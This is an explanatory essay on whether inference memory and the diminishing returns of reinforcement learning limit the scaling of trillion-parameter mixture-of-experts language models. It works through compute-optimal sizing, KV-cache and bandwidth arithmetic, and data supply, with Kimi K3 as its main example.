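# Inference memory and reinforcement learning returns as limits on scaling trillion-parameter AI models

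## What is being scaled, and where the limits might lie

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. Companies have improved these models chiefly by scaling them, which means using more parameters, more training text and more computation. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The largest models with published sizes now have more than a trillion parameters.

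A company that has trained a model must also run it for customers, which is called inference or serving. The amount of fast memory on the chips and the speed at which they can read it matter as much for inference as arithmetic does. They also matter for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has used far more computing since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Scaling might therefore stop for either of two reasons. Memory may cap the useful size of a model before training compute does, or reinforcement learning, which has grown very fast from almost nothing, may soon bring too little improvement to justify the computing it uses.

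### One model, from pretraining to serving

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because Moonshot published figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep private. The sizes and training budgets reported for those three companies' models are nearly always outside estimates. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

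Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model with published figures, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token (the natural logarithm of 2), and a model that gives it a probability of one scores zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, regards most other techniques in AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

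The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which calculated this from figures OpenAI published in November 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. In 2025 many people had doubted that pretraining was still worthwhile, and *AI in 2025* (Leech, 2025), a review of that year, records that the big pretraining runs had disappointed. If pretraining is still worthwhile, the other possible limits on larger models matter a good deal.

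K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, an older and much smaller model, has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two experts per layer. *MELINOE* (2026), a paper on running such models in little memory, lists 46.7 billion total parameters for Mixtral, of which 12.9 billion are active, meaning they are used for any one token. The ratio of total to active parameters, called the sparsity ratio, is 3.6. The other 33.8 billion parameters belong to the six unused experts in each layer, so one expert, added up over the layers, has about 5.6 billion. Subtracting two experts from the active parameters leaves about 1.6 billion that every token uses.

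The number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, while memory depends on total parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts and so all of them must be in memory. Mixtral's weights fill 93.4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but each token takes only as much arithmetic as it would in a model with 12.9 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, compares a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters to a 14-billion-parameter "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. The mixture needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic and about twice the memory.

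Developers have since pushed this trade much further. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, which gives it 104 billion active parameters and a sparsity ratio of 27. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, a ratio of 33. Adding experts brings diminishing returns. *token economics* (2026), a blog post on the cost of serving, cites research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters roughly matched a dense model with 1.3 billion, and estimates that 64 times the parameters gave about a fourfold reduction in active ones. A company with spare memory still benefits, because the reduction applies to every token it processes.

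After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. Developers fine-tune it on examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In a programming task, a rollout can include opening files, running tests and repairing mistakes, and Moonshot built its RL system for K3 to handle such rollouts at lengths of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek instead used fine-tuning and RL to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all, a step called distillation. In both cases, a model had to generate its attempts before they could be scored.

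During RL, a model generates text much as it does for paying customers, in two phases. In prefill, the chips process the input text, many tokens at once. In decoding, they produce the output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often limited by arithmetic and decoding as limited by memory.

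The difference comes from how often the chips have to fetch the weights. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a chip can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to all 10,000. When generating output for a single user, it has to fetch them again for each token. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that prefill multiplies a matrix by a matrix while decoding multiplies a matrix by a vector, so decoding does orders of magnitude less arithmetic per byte fetched. Chip development has widened the mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory speed. Ma and Patterson note that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

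Batching recovers part of the loss by decoding for many users together, so that the chips fetch the weights once for all of them. K3 is a mixture of experts, and a single token uses under 2 per cent of the experts in a layer, but different users' tokens use different ones. If the router spread its choices evenly and independently, a batch of 256 tokens would use about 99 per cent of them. The chips would then read nearly the whole model at every step, so a larger total parameter count would increase reading time as well as memory use.

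Every request also needs its own KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let the model continue a text without reprocessing it from the start. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3's cache at 22.9 GiB for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what the older dense model Llama-3.1-70B would need. According to the launch post from Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, each weight takes 4 bits, so the whole model takes roughly 1.4 terabytes. Fewer than sixty million-token requests at once would use as much memory as the model itself.

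Weights and KV cache both sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Designers can fit only a limited number of stacks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a recent type of HBM needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, so it has to sit directly against the processor's edge, and only two of the four sides are free for it. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 chip, carries 288 gigabytes, so K3's weights alone would fill the memory of five or six of these chips.

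Yet Kimi recommends serving K3 on a scale-up domain of 64 or more accelerators, a group linked closely enough to serve one model almost as a single machine. The extra chips hold KV caches for more users, and tokens come faster because each chip reads only its own share of the weights. Prices follow the same pattern as the hardware: $3 per million tokens of new input, $15 per million tokens of output, and 30 cents per million tokens of input whose KV cache is still stored from an earlier request. Prices include a margin, so they track costs only loosely.

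### Two claims from 2025

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that memory was holding model size back and, as *AI in 2025* reports, expected Nvidia's systems to delay models of around 30 trillion total parameters until about late 2028. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case about reinforcement learning in October 2025; the essay is Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*

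The memory argument starts with training, where a company with a bigger budget gets the lowest loss by spending part of it on more text and part on a larger model. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a later revision of the argument, Nesov (2026) assumes that the best number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a hundred times the compute favours ten times as many. If the sparsity ratio stays the same, total parameters also grow tenfold. The larger model takes more memory to store, and the chips have to read more memory each time it writes a token. RL adds to the burden because the model must write an enormous number of tokens before it is ready for sale. At Nesov's target speed of 80 tokens a second, a rollout with 100,000 tokens of output takes about 21 minutes, and a slower model lengthens every round of training. If budgets grow faster than memory,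 a company will eventually be able to afford to train models that are too large to run usefully.

Several steps in this argument may not hold. In *token economics*, compute limits active parameters and the size of the scale-up domain limits total parameters. A company short of memory can therefore lower the sparsity ratio by using surplus compute for more active parameters while keeping the total fixed. It can also train a smaller model on more text and accept a somewhat higher loss. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits or shrink the KV cache. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 did, despite having more active parameters. Each generation of hardware also brings more HBM and often larger domains. Estimating how far these changes raise the limit requires figures that the argument in outline does not include.

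Ord's claim would hold even without memory limits, because it concerns how much compute each further step of RL requires. Suppose RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Making it ten times larger raises the total for the training run from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. Beyond that, ten times the RL means close to ten times the total. The charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models show performance rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase, so a gain that adds a few per cent to total compute early on would later require several times the whole compute budget.

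Estimates of how close the leading companies were to that crossing in 2025 are mostly inferred from indirect evidence. OpenAI's charts gave no absolute compute figures. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a version of the essay from the following month, Ord relies on a chart in xAI's launch video to suggest that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

Ord distinguishes RL scaling from inference scaling, which raises performance by letting a model generate more tokens for each task. RL made long chains of reasoning productive, and Ord expects most further gains to come from making them longer. A company that turns from RL to longer outputs must run the extra computation on every task, during decoding, the phase where memory is the bottleneck. *AI in 2025* argues both that pretraining could not yet grow because most inference chips were too small for the resulting models, and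 that more RL would help less than it had.

### Three meanings of "limit"

In debates about scaling AI models, "limit" can mean that something is physically impossible, that it is too expensive to sell, or that it has to wait for better hardware.

The memory argument gives little reason to think that larger models are physically impossible to run. Engineers can spread a model over several scale-up domains, although the links between them are slower. But the chips have to read the weights before they can finish each token, which sets a minimum time per token. On a given set of chips, a larger model therefore runs more slowly, and beyond some size it would be too slow to be useful.

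Cost is the more plausible obstacle. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) treats serving as a tradeoff between the cost of a token and the speed at which tokens arrive. No single size makes a model impossible to serve, but at some size customers would rather buy something else. *AI in 2025* likewise holds that serving a model of about 4 trillion total parameters was not worthwhile that year because of inference cost and hardware, that scaling laws had not broken down, and that post-training was roughly 30 times more efficient at the margin. The review doesn't show how it derived the 30-fold figure. A commercial limit of this sort can also move quickly. K3, for example, went on general sale in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

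If inference memory only delays scaling, models would grow once enough of the right hardware is in place, which anyone can check. Nesov now thinks the constraint was tightest in 2024 and expects pretraining compute to be the binding constraint from 2028. But the new hardware may be expensive. Ma and Patterson find that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary memory fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025. Models that had to wait for larger domains could therefore still be too expensive to sell once those domains are available.

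The claimed limit on RL is expense, and waiting for better chips would ease it less than it would ease the memory limit. Better chips make each FLOP cheaper, but only a better RL method would change how many times larger the next run must be to bring the same gain.

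## How large a model a training budget calls for

The compute-optimal model size is the one that gives the lowest pretraining loss for a given training budget. On the same budget, a larger model trains on too little text to make full use of its parameters, and a smaller one has too few parameters to learn as much from its text. Memory limits a company only if the compute-optimal size is larger than its hardware can serve, so judging whether memory is a limit requires an estimate of that size.

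### Parameters against text

A model performs about two FLOPs per active parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a second pass, which runs backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the first. That makes six FLOPs per active parameter per token. For N active parameters and D tokens of text, training compute is therefore

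C = 6ND

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this formula with a more detailed count for mixture-of-experts models and found the two close at every sparsity level it tested.

Suppose the best number of tokens is r for each active parameter. Then D = rN, the budget is C = 6rN², and

N = √(C/6r) and D = √(rC/6)

An error in the ratio r causes a smaller error in model size. If r is four times too high, the model will be half the size it should be.

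The square root assumes that r stays the same at every budget. Scaling laws usually write the loss as a/N^α + b/D^β + e. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the text grows, and e is the loss that neither can remove. The best N and D grow in proportion, keeping r constant, only if the exponents α and β are equal. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Greater Leverage* that the best model size and the best amount of text for a mixture of experts grow at nearly the same rate, as compute to the powers 0.51 and 0.49 respectively.

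The usual value of r comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found in 2022 that dense models did best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Later measurements vary. Nesov's May 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* cites the report on Meta's Llama 3 for a ratio of 40 at a much larger budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer datasets and finds no trend in it as compute grew.

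A budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is roughly a 2024 budget. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the runs behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twice that if the companies used 8-bit arithmetic. This is an outside estimate, which Nesov inferred from 100,000 chips and an assumed 40 per cent utilisation. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula gives about 2 trillion active parameters and 41 trillion tokens with r = 20, and about 1 trillion active parameters and 82 trillion tokens with r = 80.

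Nesov's own figure for this budget is about 1 trillion active parameters, which implies a ratio r = C/6N² of 83. Nesov has also reached 1 trillion by assuming a ratio of 120 and the same chips running for four months in 8-bit arithmetic. That budget is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the formula again gives roughly 1.1 trillion.

Nesov has given two model sizes for the gigawatt sites of 2026, 3 trillion and 4 trillion active parameters, which differ mainly because they assume different amounts of compute. *Slowdown After 2028* projects about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. At that budget, a model with 3 trillion active parameters would train on 74 tokens per active parameter, and one with 4 trillion on only 42. Nesov's 4 trillion figure is for a system of 600,000 Google chips and assumes a ratio of 120, which requires about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

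All of these ratios are well above 20 because a mixture of experts is best trained on more text per active parameter than a dense model. Nesov estimated from Abnar and colleagues' measurements that the ratio is about three times the dense one when one expert in 8 is active and six times when one in 32 is. Multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 by these factors gives 120 and 240. But the largest budget in those experiments was 10²¹ FLOP, so applying these multipliers to a frontier run means extrapolating by a factor of half a million.

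Other measurements also show that the ratio of tokens to active parameters rises with the number of experts, but the evidence conflicts on whether the gap between mixture-of-experts (MoE) and dense models widens or narrows with scale. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) list the best configurations at several budgets. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their 32-expert model uses 37 tokens per active parameter and their dense model 6, a gap of more than sixfold. At 10²² FLOP, the figures are 11 and 5, a gap of 2.4 times. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) draws on the same allocations and confirms only that the ratio rises with expert count at each budget. The formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted imply instead that the gap widens with scale, from about 2.6 times at the top of their range to 6.5 times if extended to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

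That extrapolation spans a factor of more than a million, but its result, about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 65 trillion tokens, is close to Nesov's figure.

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Training tokens | Basis for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | Hoffmann and colleagues, dense |
| 40 | 1.4 trillion | 58 trillion | Llama 3, dense |
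| 51 | 1.3 trillion | 65 trillion | Tian and colleagues, extrapolated |
| 80 | 1.0 trillion | 82 trillion | Close to the ratio Nesov's 1 trillion implies |
| 120 | 0.8 trillion | 100 trillion | *Slowdown After 2028*, one expert in 8 active |
| 240 | 0.6 trillion | 141 trillion | *Slowdown After 2028*, one expert in 32 active |

A fair reading of the evidence is that a mixture of experts trained on this budget should have between 0.6 and 1.4 trillion active parameters. Nesov's estimate is well within that range, but nobody has published an experiment near that size.

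### From active to total parameters

If one in eight parameters is active (a sparsity ratio of 8), a model with 1 trillion active parameters has 8 trillion in total, and one with 3 to 4 trillion active has 24 to 32 trillion. Nesov's forecast about models of around 30 trillion parameters comes from this multiplication, so it depends at least as much on the choice of sparsity as on the training budget.

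A sparser model also wants a higher r, which lowers the active count a little. With Nesov's ratios, moving from one in 8 to one in 32 takes the active parameters from 0.83 to 0.59 trillion and the total from about 7 to 19 trillion. The company saves 29 per cent of the arithmetic per token and needs 2.8 times the memory. (The totals are slightly too high, because Abnar and colleagues counted experts and some parameters lie outside the experts.)

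The company gets a lower loss from the same compute in return for that memory. Tian and colleagues held the arithmetic per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss kept falling up to the sparsest setting, in which 0.8 per cent of experts were active, but each increase in the number of experts lowered it by less. From over 300 training runs, they predicted that a model with about 3 per cent of its experts active would need less than a seventh of a dense model's compute at 10²² FLOP. They then trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

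Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, also found no best level of sparsity when they counted only FLOPs. Their fitted loss kept falling up to the sparsest level in their data, with 98.5 per cent of parameters inactive. They did find a limit when they counted time on real chips. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. With 32 Nvidia B200 chips for five days, neither the best design by FLOPs nor any design sparser than 96 per cent could finish training in time. A less sparse design reached a predicted loss 0.031 lower. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the extra time chips spend choosing experts, moving their weights and exchanging data, and to each expert receiving too few tokens at a time for efficient arithmetic.

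These experiments put no limit on total parameters. A company with limited memory needs experiments that fix the total, and those lead to different advice. Abnar and colleagues found that a model of fixed total size has an optimal level of sparsity, which falls as the training budget rises. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It was 32 or more at 10²¹ FLOP, 8 at 10²³ and 1, a plain dense model, at 10²⁴. This happens because, when the total cannot grow, a bigger budget has to go into more text or more active parameters, and adding text alone brings diminishing returns.

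*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the best active share at 40 per cent for a model of 30 billion total parameters and 22 per cent for one of 671 billion. Kimi K3, at under 4 per cent, is far sparser. Developers accept some extra loss for a given total because inactive parameters require no arithmetic, and the paper recommends a range of active shares from this theoretical best down to a more economical value. A developer short of memory can therefore lower the sparsity ratio considerably. An 8-trillion-parameter model could become a 4-trillion one with the same trillion active, with some increase in loss.

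A lower pretraining loss also doesn't always mean better performance on the tasks a company cares about. Abnar and colleagues found that their sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, and they suspect this is because sparser models do less arithmetic per token. Longer written reasoning may compensate. On school mathematics problems, the one mixture of experts they tested gained more from each extra word of reasoning than they would expect of a dense model with as many active parameters. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaks near 20 training tokens per total parameter and falls if the model is larger relative to its training data. Nesov's 8-trillion-parameter model, trained on 82 trillion tokens, would have about 10. If the finding holds at that scale,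 the best total for reasoning would be nearer 4 trillion parameters, and memory would become a limit correspondingly later.

### Counting the tokens a model will serve

Compute-optimal training minimises the loss at the end of training and ignores what happens afterwards. Every token the model later reads or writes for a customer costs another two FLOPs per active parameter, since serving needs no backward pass. If the company serves T tokens over the model's life, its whole bill is

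6ND + 2NT

Ludziejewski and colleagues use this sum to choose model sizes. Serving takes as much compute as training once T reaches 3D, which is about 245 trillion tokens for the model with 1 trillion active parameters and 82 trillion training tokens.

A smaller N cuts both terms, and the company can make up the lost quality by training on more text. If, for illustration, both exponents in the loss formula are 0.3, a model half the size reaches the same loss with 2.4 times as much text, about 196 trillion tokens. Training it takes 20 per cent more compute, but it saves about a trillion FLOPs on each token served, which offsets the extra training after roughly 100 trillion tokens. A company that expects to serve many more tokens than this should train an even smaller model. The memory traffic of decoding, which the FLOP count leaves out, is a further reason to keep models small.

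Developers train small models for a very long time. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 per active parameter. The sizes of closed models are guesses, but *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 below the compute-optimal size even for 2024 budgets. Small models are weak evidence of a memory limit, because serving costs alone would lead a company to build them.

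The compute needed for reinforcement learning (RL) also grows with model size. The model uses 2N FLOPs to generate each token of a rollout, and training on that token takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. An RL stage as large as our pretraining run would cover about 60 trillion such tokens at 1 trillion active parameters, or twice as many at half that size. RL also reduces the compute left for pretraining. If the company has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total and gives half to RL, pretraining gets 2.5 × 10²⁶, and at r = 80 the best size drops from 1 trillion to about 0.7 trillion active parameters.

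A larger model may still be the better choice. A model learns little from RL on tasks it never solves, and a larger model may solve more of them at the start and need fewer attempts. RL presumably has a compute-optimal model size, as pretraining does, that balances how much practice the budget allows against how much the model can learn from it. The scaling laws above cannot locate that size because they were all fitted to pretraining loss.

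### Whether there is enough text

At r = 80 tokens per active parameter, a model with 4 trillion active parameters needs 320 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* gives similar amounts for a budget of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP: 280 trillion tokens for a model that activates one expert in 8, and 400 trillion for one that activates one in 32. With 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Nesov thought possible by 2028 or 2029, a model that activates one in 32 would need 1,400 trillion.

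Nesov cites an estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a raw web collection of 280 trillion tokens, of which a strict quality filter keeps 2.4 per cent, or less than 7 trillion. Developers evidently filter less strictly or have other sources, since Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and Meta 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The amount of usable text can therefore be anywhere from 7 to 280 trillion tokens, depending on how much low-quality text a developer will accept. A company with 40 trillion tokens would have to train on them eight times to reach 320 trillion.

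Nesov relied on a 2023 study of dense models, in which up to about five passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and up to 15 still helped somewhat. Jha and colleagues repeated the experiment with mixtures of experts of up to 8.5 billion total parameters, keeping the number of training tokens fixed while shrinking the pool of distinct text. Repetition hurt their dense models only slightly at 8 passes, but it began to hurt the mixtures of experts at 4. The mixtures still outperformed dense models at 16 passes but did worse at 32. The damage grew with total parameters, which is a problem for the very large models in Nesov's forecast. Each expert processes only a narrow slice of the text, and it appears to memorise that slice when the text is repeated.

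Some of the damage from repetition is avoidable. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let mixtures of experts beat dense models even beyond 64 passes over the same data, although no method fully matched fresh text. Jha and colleagues also found that one pass over unfiltered web text worked better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they expect a looser filter with fewer repeats to beat both. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objected that the repetition studies used small datasets, and that a collection of 40 trillion tokens may already explain the same ideas many times over, so that further passes add less than the studies suggest. Another reader replied that rare facts still appear too seldom for a model to learn them well, and that more text helps with those. Neither claim has been tested directly at the relevant scale.

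Synthetic text, which a model writes for use in training, could enlarge the data supply with little compute. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write 160 trillion tokens, under 1 per cent of a budget of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It is still unclear how much a model learns from a synthetic token compared with a new one written by a person. If it learns nearly as much, the data limit mostly goes away.

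If training text is scarce, the best model size changes. Suppose a company has 40 trillion tokens and is willing to train on them four times, for 160 trillion in all. At 80 tokens per active parameter (r = 80), that is enough for a budget of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP can spend the remainder only on a larger model, with about 4.2 trillion active parameters instead of 2.9 trillion. At a sparsity ratio of 8, total parameters rise from 23 to 33 trillion. A shortage of text therefore favours larger models, which need more memory, while serving costs favour smaller ones. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives 52 trillion active parameters with only three tokens each, which would be a poor use of the money. Nesov expected the compute to go to other uses by then, such as training on video.

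## What serving a large model demands of memory and bandwidth

The gigawatt sites of 2026 give a company enough compute to train a model with roughly 23 to 33 trillion total parameters, if one in eight is active. Whether the company can also serve that model depends on how much HBM its machines hold and how fast their chips can read it to produce each token.

### One decoding step

In a decoding step, the chips go through the model's layers in order. At each layer, they read that layer's weights and every request's KV cache for that layer from HBM, then compute the layer's output. After the last layer, each request in the batch has one new token, its KV cache grows by one entry, and the next step begins.

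Let P be the model's total parameters, N its active parameters and b the number of bytes that store each parameter. The batch has B requests, each with K bytes of KV cache. The machine has M bytes of HBM, reads W bytes per second and performs F FLOPs per second. The weights and caches have to fit in memory together:

bP + BK ≤ M

The chips have to read all of this at every step, so a step takes at least

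t = (bP + BK) / W

Each user then receives at most 1/t tokens per second. The formula assumes a batch large enough that almost every expert is needed by at least one request. With 32 requests and evenly spread routing, Kimi K3 would use about 44 per cent of the experts in each layer, so t can be lower than the formula gives for small batches.

The arithmetic for one step takes about 2BN/F seconds, where B is the number of requests in the batch, N is the number of parameters, and F is the number of operations the chips perform per second. Chips can fetch the next weights while they calculate, so a step takes roughly as long as the slower of fetching and calculating. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 16 Google chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per request. A step takes at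 least 2.5 milliseconds for a batch of 4 requests and at least about 21 milliseconds for a batch of 256. The larger batch produces 64 times as many tokens per step, but each user waits about eight times as long for each token.

If weights and caches fill the memory, the minimum latency is M/W, the time to read all of HBM once. This is about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 lecture by the head of the chip startup MatX. Pope uses 20 milliseconds as a rule of thumb across several generations of HBM. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Flashcards* (2026), revision notes for the lecture, treats anything faster than 20 milliseconds as impossible, but that is true only when the memory is full. A model that fills a tenth of the memory can run much faster if it serves few users at once.

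### How many requests keep the chips busy

A larger batch adds arithmetic but no extra weight reading, so at some size the two take equally long. Ignoring the KV cache for now, this happens when 2BN/F = bP/W, which gives a critical batch size of

B* = (F/W) × (b/2) × (P/N)

F/W is the number of FLOPs a machine can perform in the time it takes to read one byte, and P/N is the sparsity ratio. With F/W = 600, one byte per parameter and a sparsity ratio of 8, B* is 600 × 0.5 × 8, or 2,400 simultaneous requests.

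A ratio of 600 is realistic for current chips. Nvidia lists its GB200 rack at 720 million billion FLOPs per second at 8 bits and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The arithmetic figure assumes a feature that skips zeros in specially pruned weights. Without that feature, arithmetic is half as fast and F/W is 625. *How fast can an LLM go?* uses somewhat lower speeds for both arithmetic and memory and gets 591, which gives a dense model a critical batch of 295.

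The formula gives a critical batch of 240 for Google's TPU v5e chip with 16-bit weights, which also agrees with a measurement. How To Scale Your Model reports that the step time of a small test network on these chips rose very slowly up to a batch of about 240 and then in proportion to the batch.

The formula depends on the model's sparsity, not its size. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope calculates a critical batch of 2,400 for DeepSeek-V3 by assuming it uses 32 of its 256 experts. The lecture's parameter counts, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion, instead give a sparsity ratio of 19 and a critical batch of about 5,700. Pope also advises using two or three times the calculated batch, because real chips fall short of their rated speeds.

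Storing weights in fewer bits lowers B* only if the arithmetic stays at the same speed. If halving the number of bits also doubles the chips' speed, B* stays the same. Kimi reports that K3 stores its weights in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit values. At the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's rack, K3's critical batch is 625 × 0.25 × 27, or about 4,200 requests.

Batch size has a large effect on cost. A company pays for a machine by the second, so the cost of a token is proportional to the time each forward pass takes divided by the batch size, and doubling a small batch nearly halves it. Pope estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times as much per token as batching them. Some AI companies sell a fast mode that is 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price, and Pope's main explanation is that they run it with smaller batches.

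Large companies have enough users to fill these batches. A batch of 2,400 with a step every 20 milliseconds produces 120,000 tokens per second, which Pope estimates is about a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini models. Finding memory for 2,400 KV caches is harder.

### How the KV cache outgrows the weights

To produce a new token, a model compares it with the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The KV cache stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. A layer keeps several such pairs in parallel, one for each "KV head". For a standard model, the cache for one request takes

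K = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 2 13B, a dense model Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers with 40 KV heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 0.8 megabytes to the KV cache, so a request with 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes. The weights take 26 gigabytes, so the caches for four such requests need more memory than the weights.

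*How To Scale Your Model* gives this model's throughput at larger batch sizes on eight TPU v5e chips. The chips produce 201 tokens per second with one request and 788 with 16, beyond which they run out of memory. At the critical batch size of 240, the KV caches would take 1.6 terabytes, about 60 times as much as the weights. Even with enough memory to hold them, throughput would reach only 964 tokens per second. If each request's cache were one fifth the size, 64 requests would fit and throughput would be 3,757 tokens per second. Later Llama models have fewer KV heads to make the cache smaller.

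Newer models have much smaller caches for their size, but their users send much longer requests. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of Nvidia slides by Sankaralingam, lists the memory that various models need with 128,000 tokens of context. Its totals imply about 31 gigabytes of cache per request for Llama 3 405B and about 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3. At 4.3 gigabytes each, 2,400 requests would need about 10 terabytes of cache, 16 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights at 8 bits.

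A larger batch does nothing to reduce the cost of reading these caches, because each request has its own. Reading the cache therefore takes the same time per token at any batch size, and so does the arithmetic. If c is the number of bytes of cache per token of context, the two are equal at a context length of

L* = 2N / (c × F/W)

At context lengths beyond L*, memory bandwidth remains the bottleneck however many users share the machine. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, K3's cache takes 22.9 GiB per million tokens, or about 24.6 kilobytes per token, even though only about a quarter of its layers keep a growing cache. With 104 billion active parameters and F/W = 625, L* is about 13,500 tokens. Counting the arithmetic of attention would raise this figure somewhat. Many programming tasks involve much longer contexts, so K3's decoding would usually be limited by bandwidth even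 with a full batch.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope applies the same relation in reverse to estimate Gemini 3.1's cache size per token, which Google keeps private. Gemini 3.1 costs 50 per cent more for requests over 200,000 tokens. If reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at that length, and if the model has 100 billion active parameters, its cache takes about 1.7 kilobytes per token, a fifteenth of K3's figure. Both conditions are guesses, and Pope thinks the result may be a little low.

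### The same model on two machines

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1.54 terabytes of HBM, so the weights alone fill 91 per cent of it. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, an eight-chip server of Nvidia's B200 generation reads 64 terabytes per second. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 72 chips, and Nvidia lists 20 terabytes of HBM and up to 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth for it. K3's weights take 7 per cent of that memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives matching figures of 278 usable gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second for each chip.

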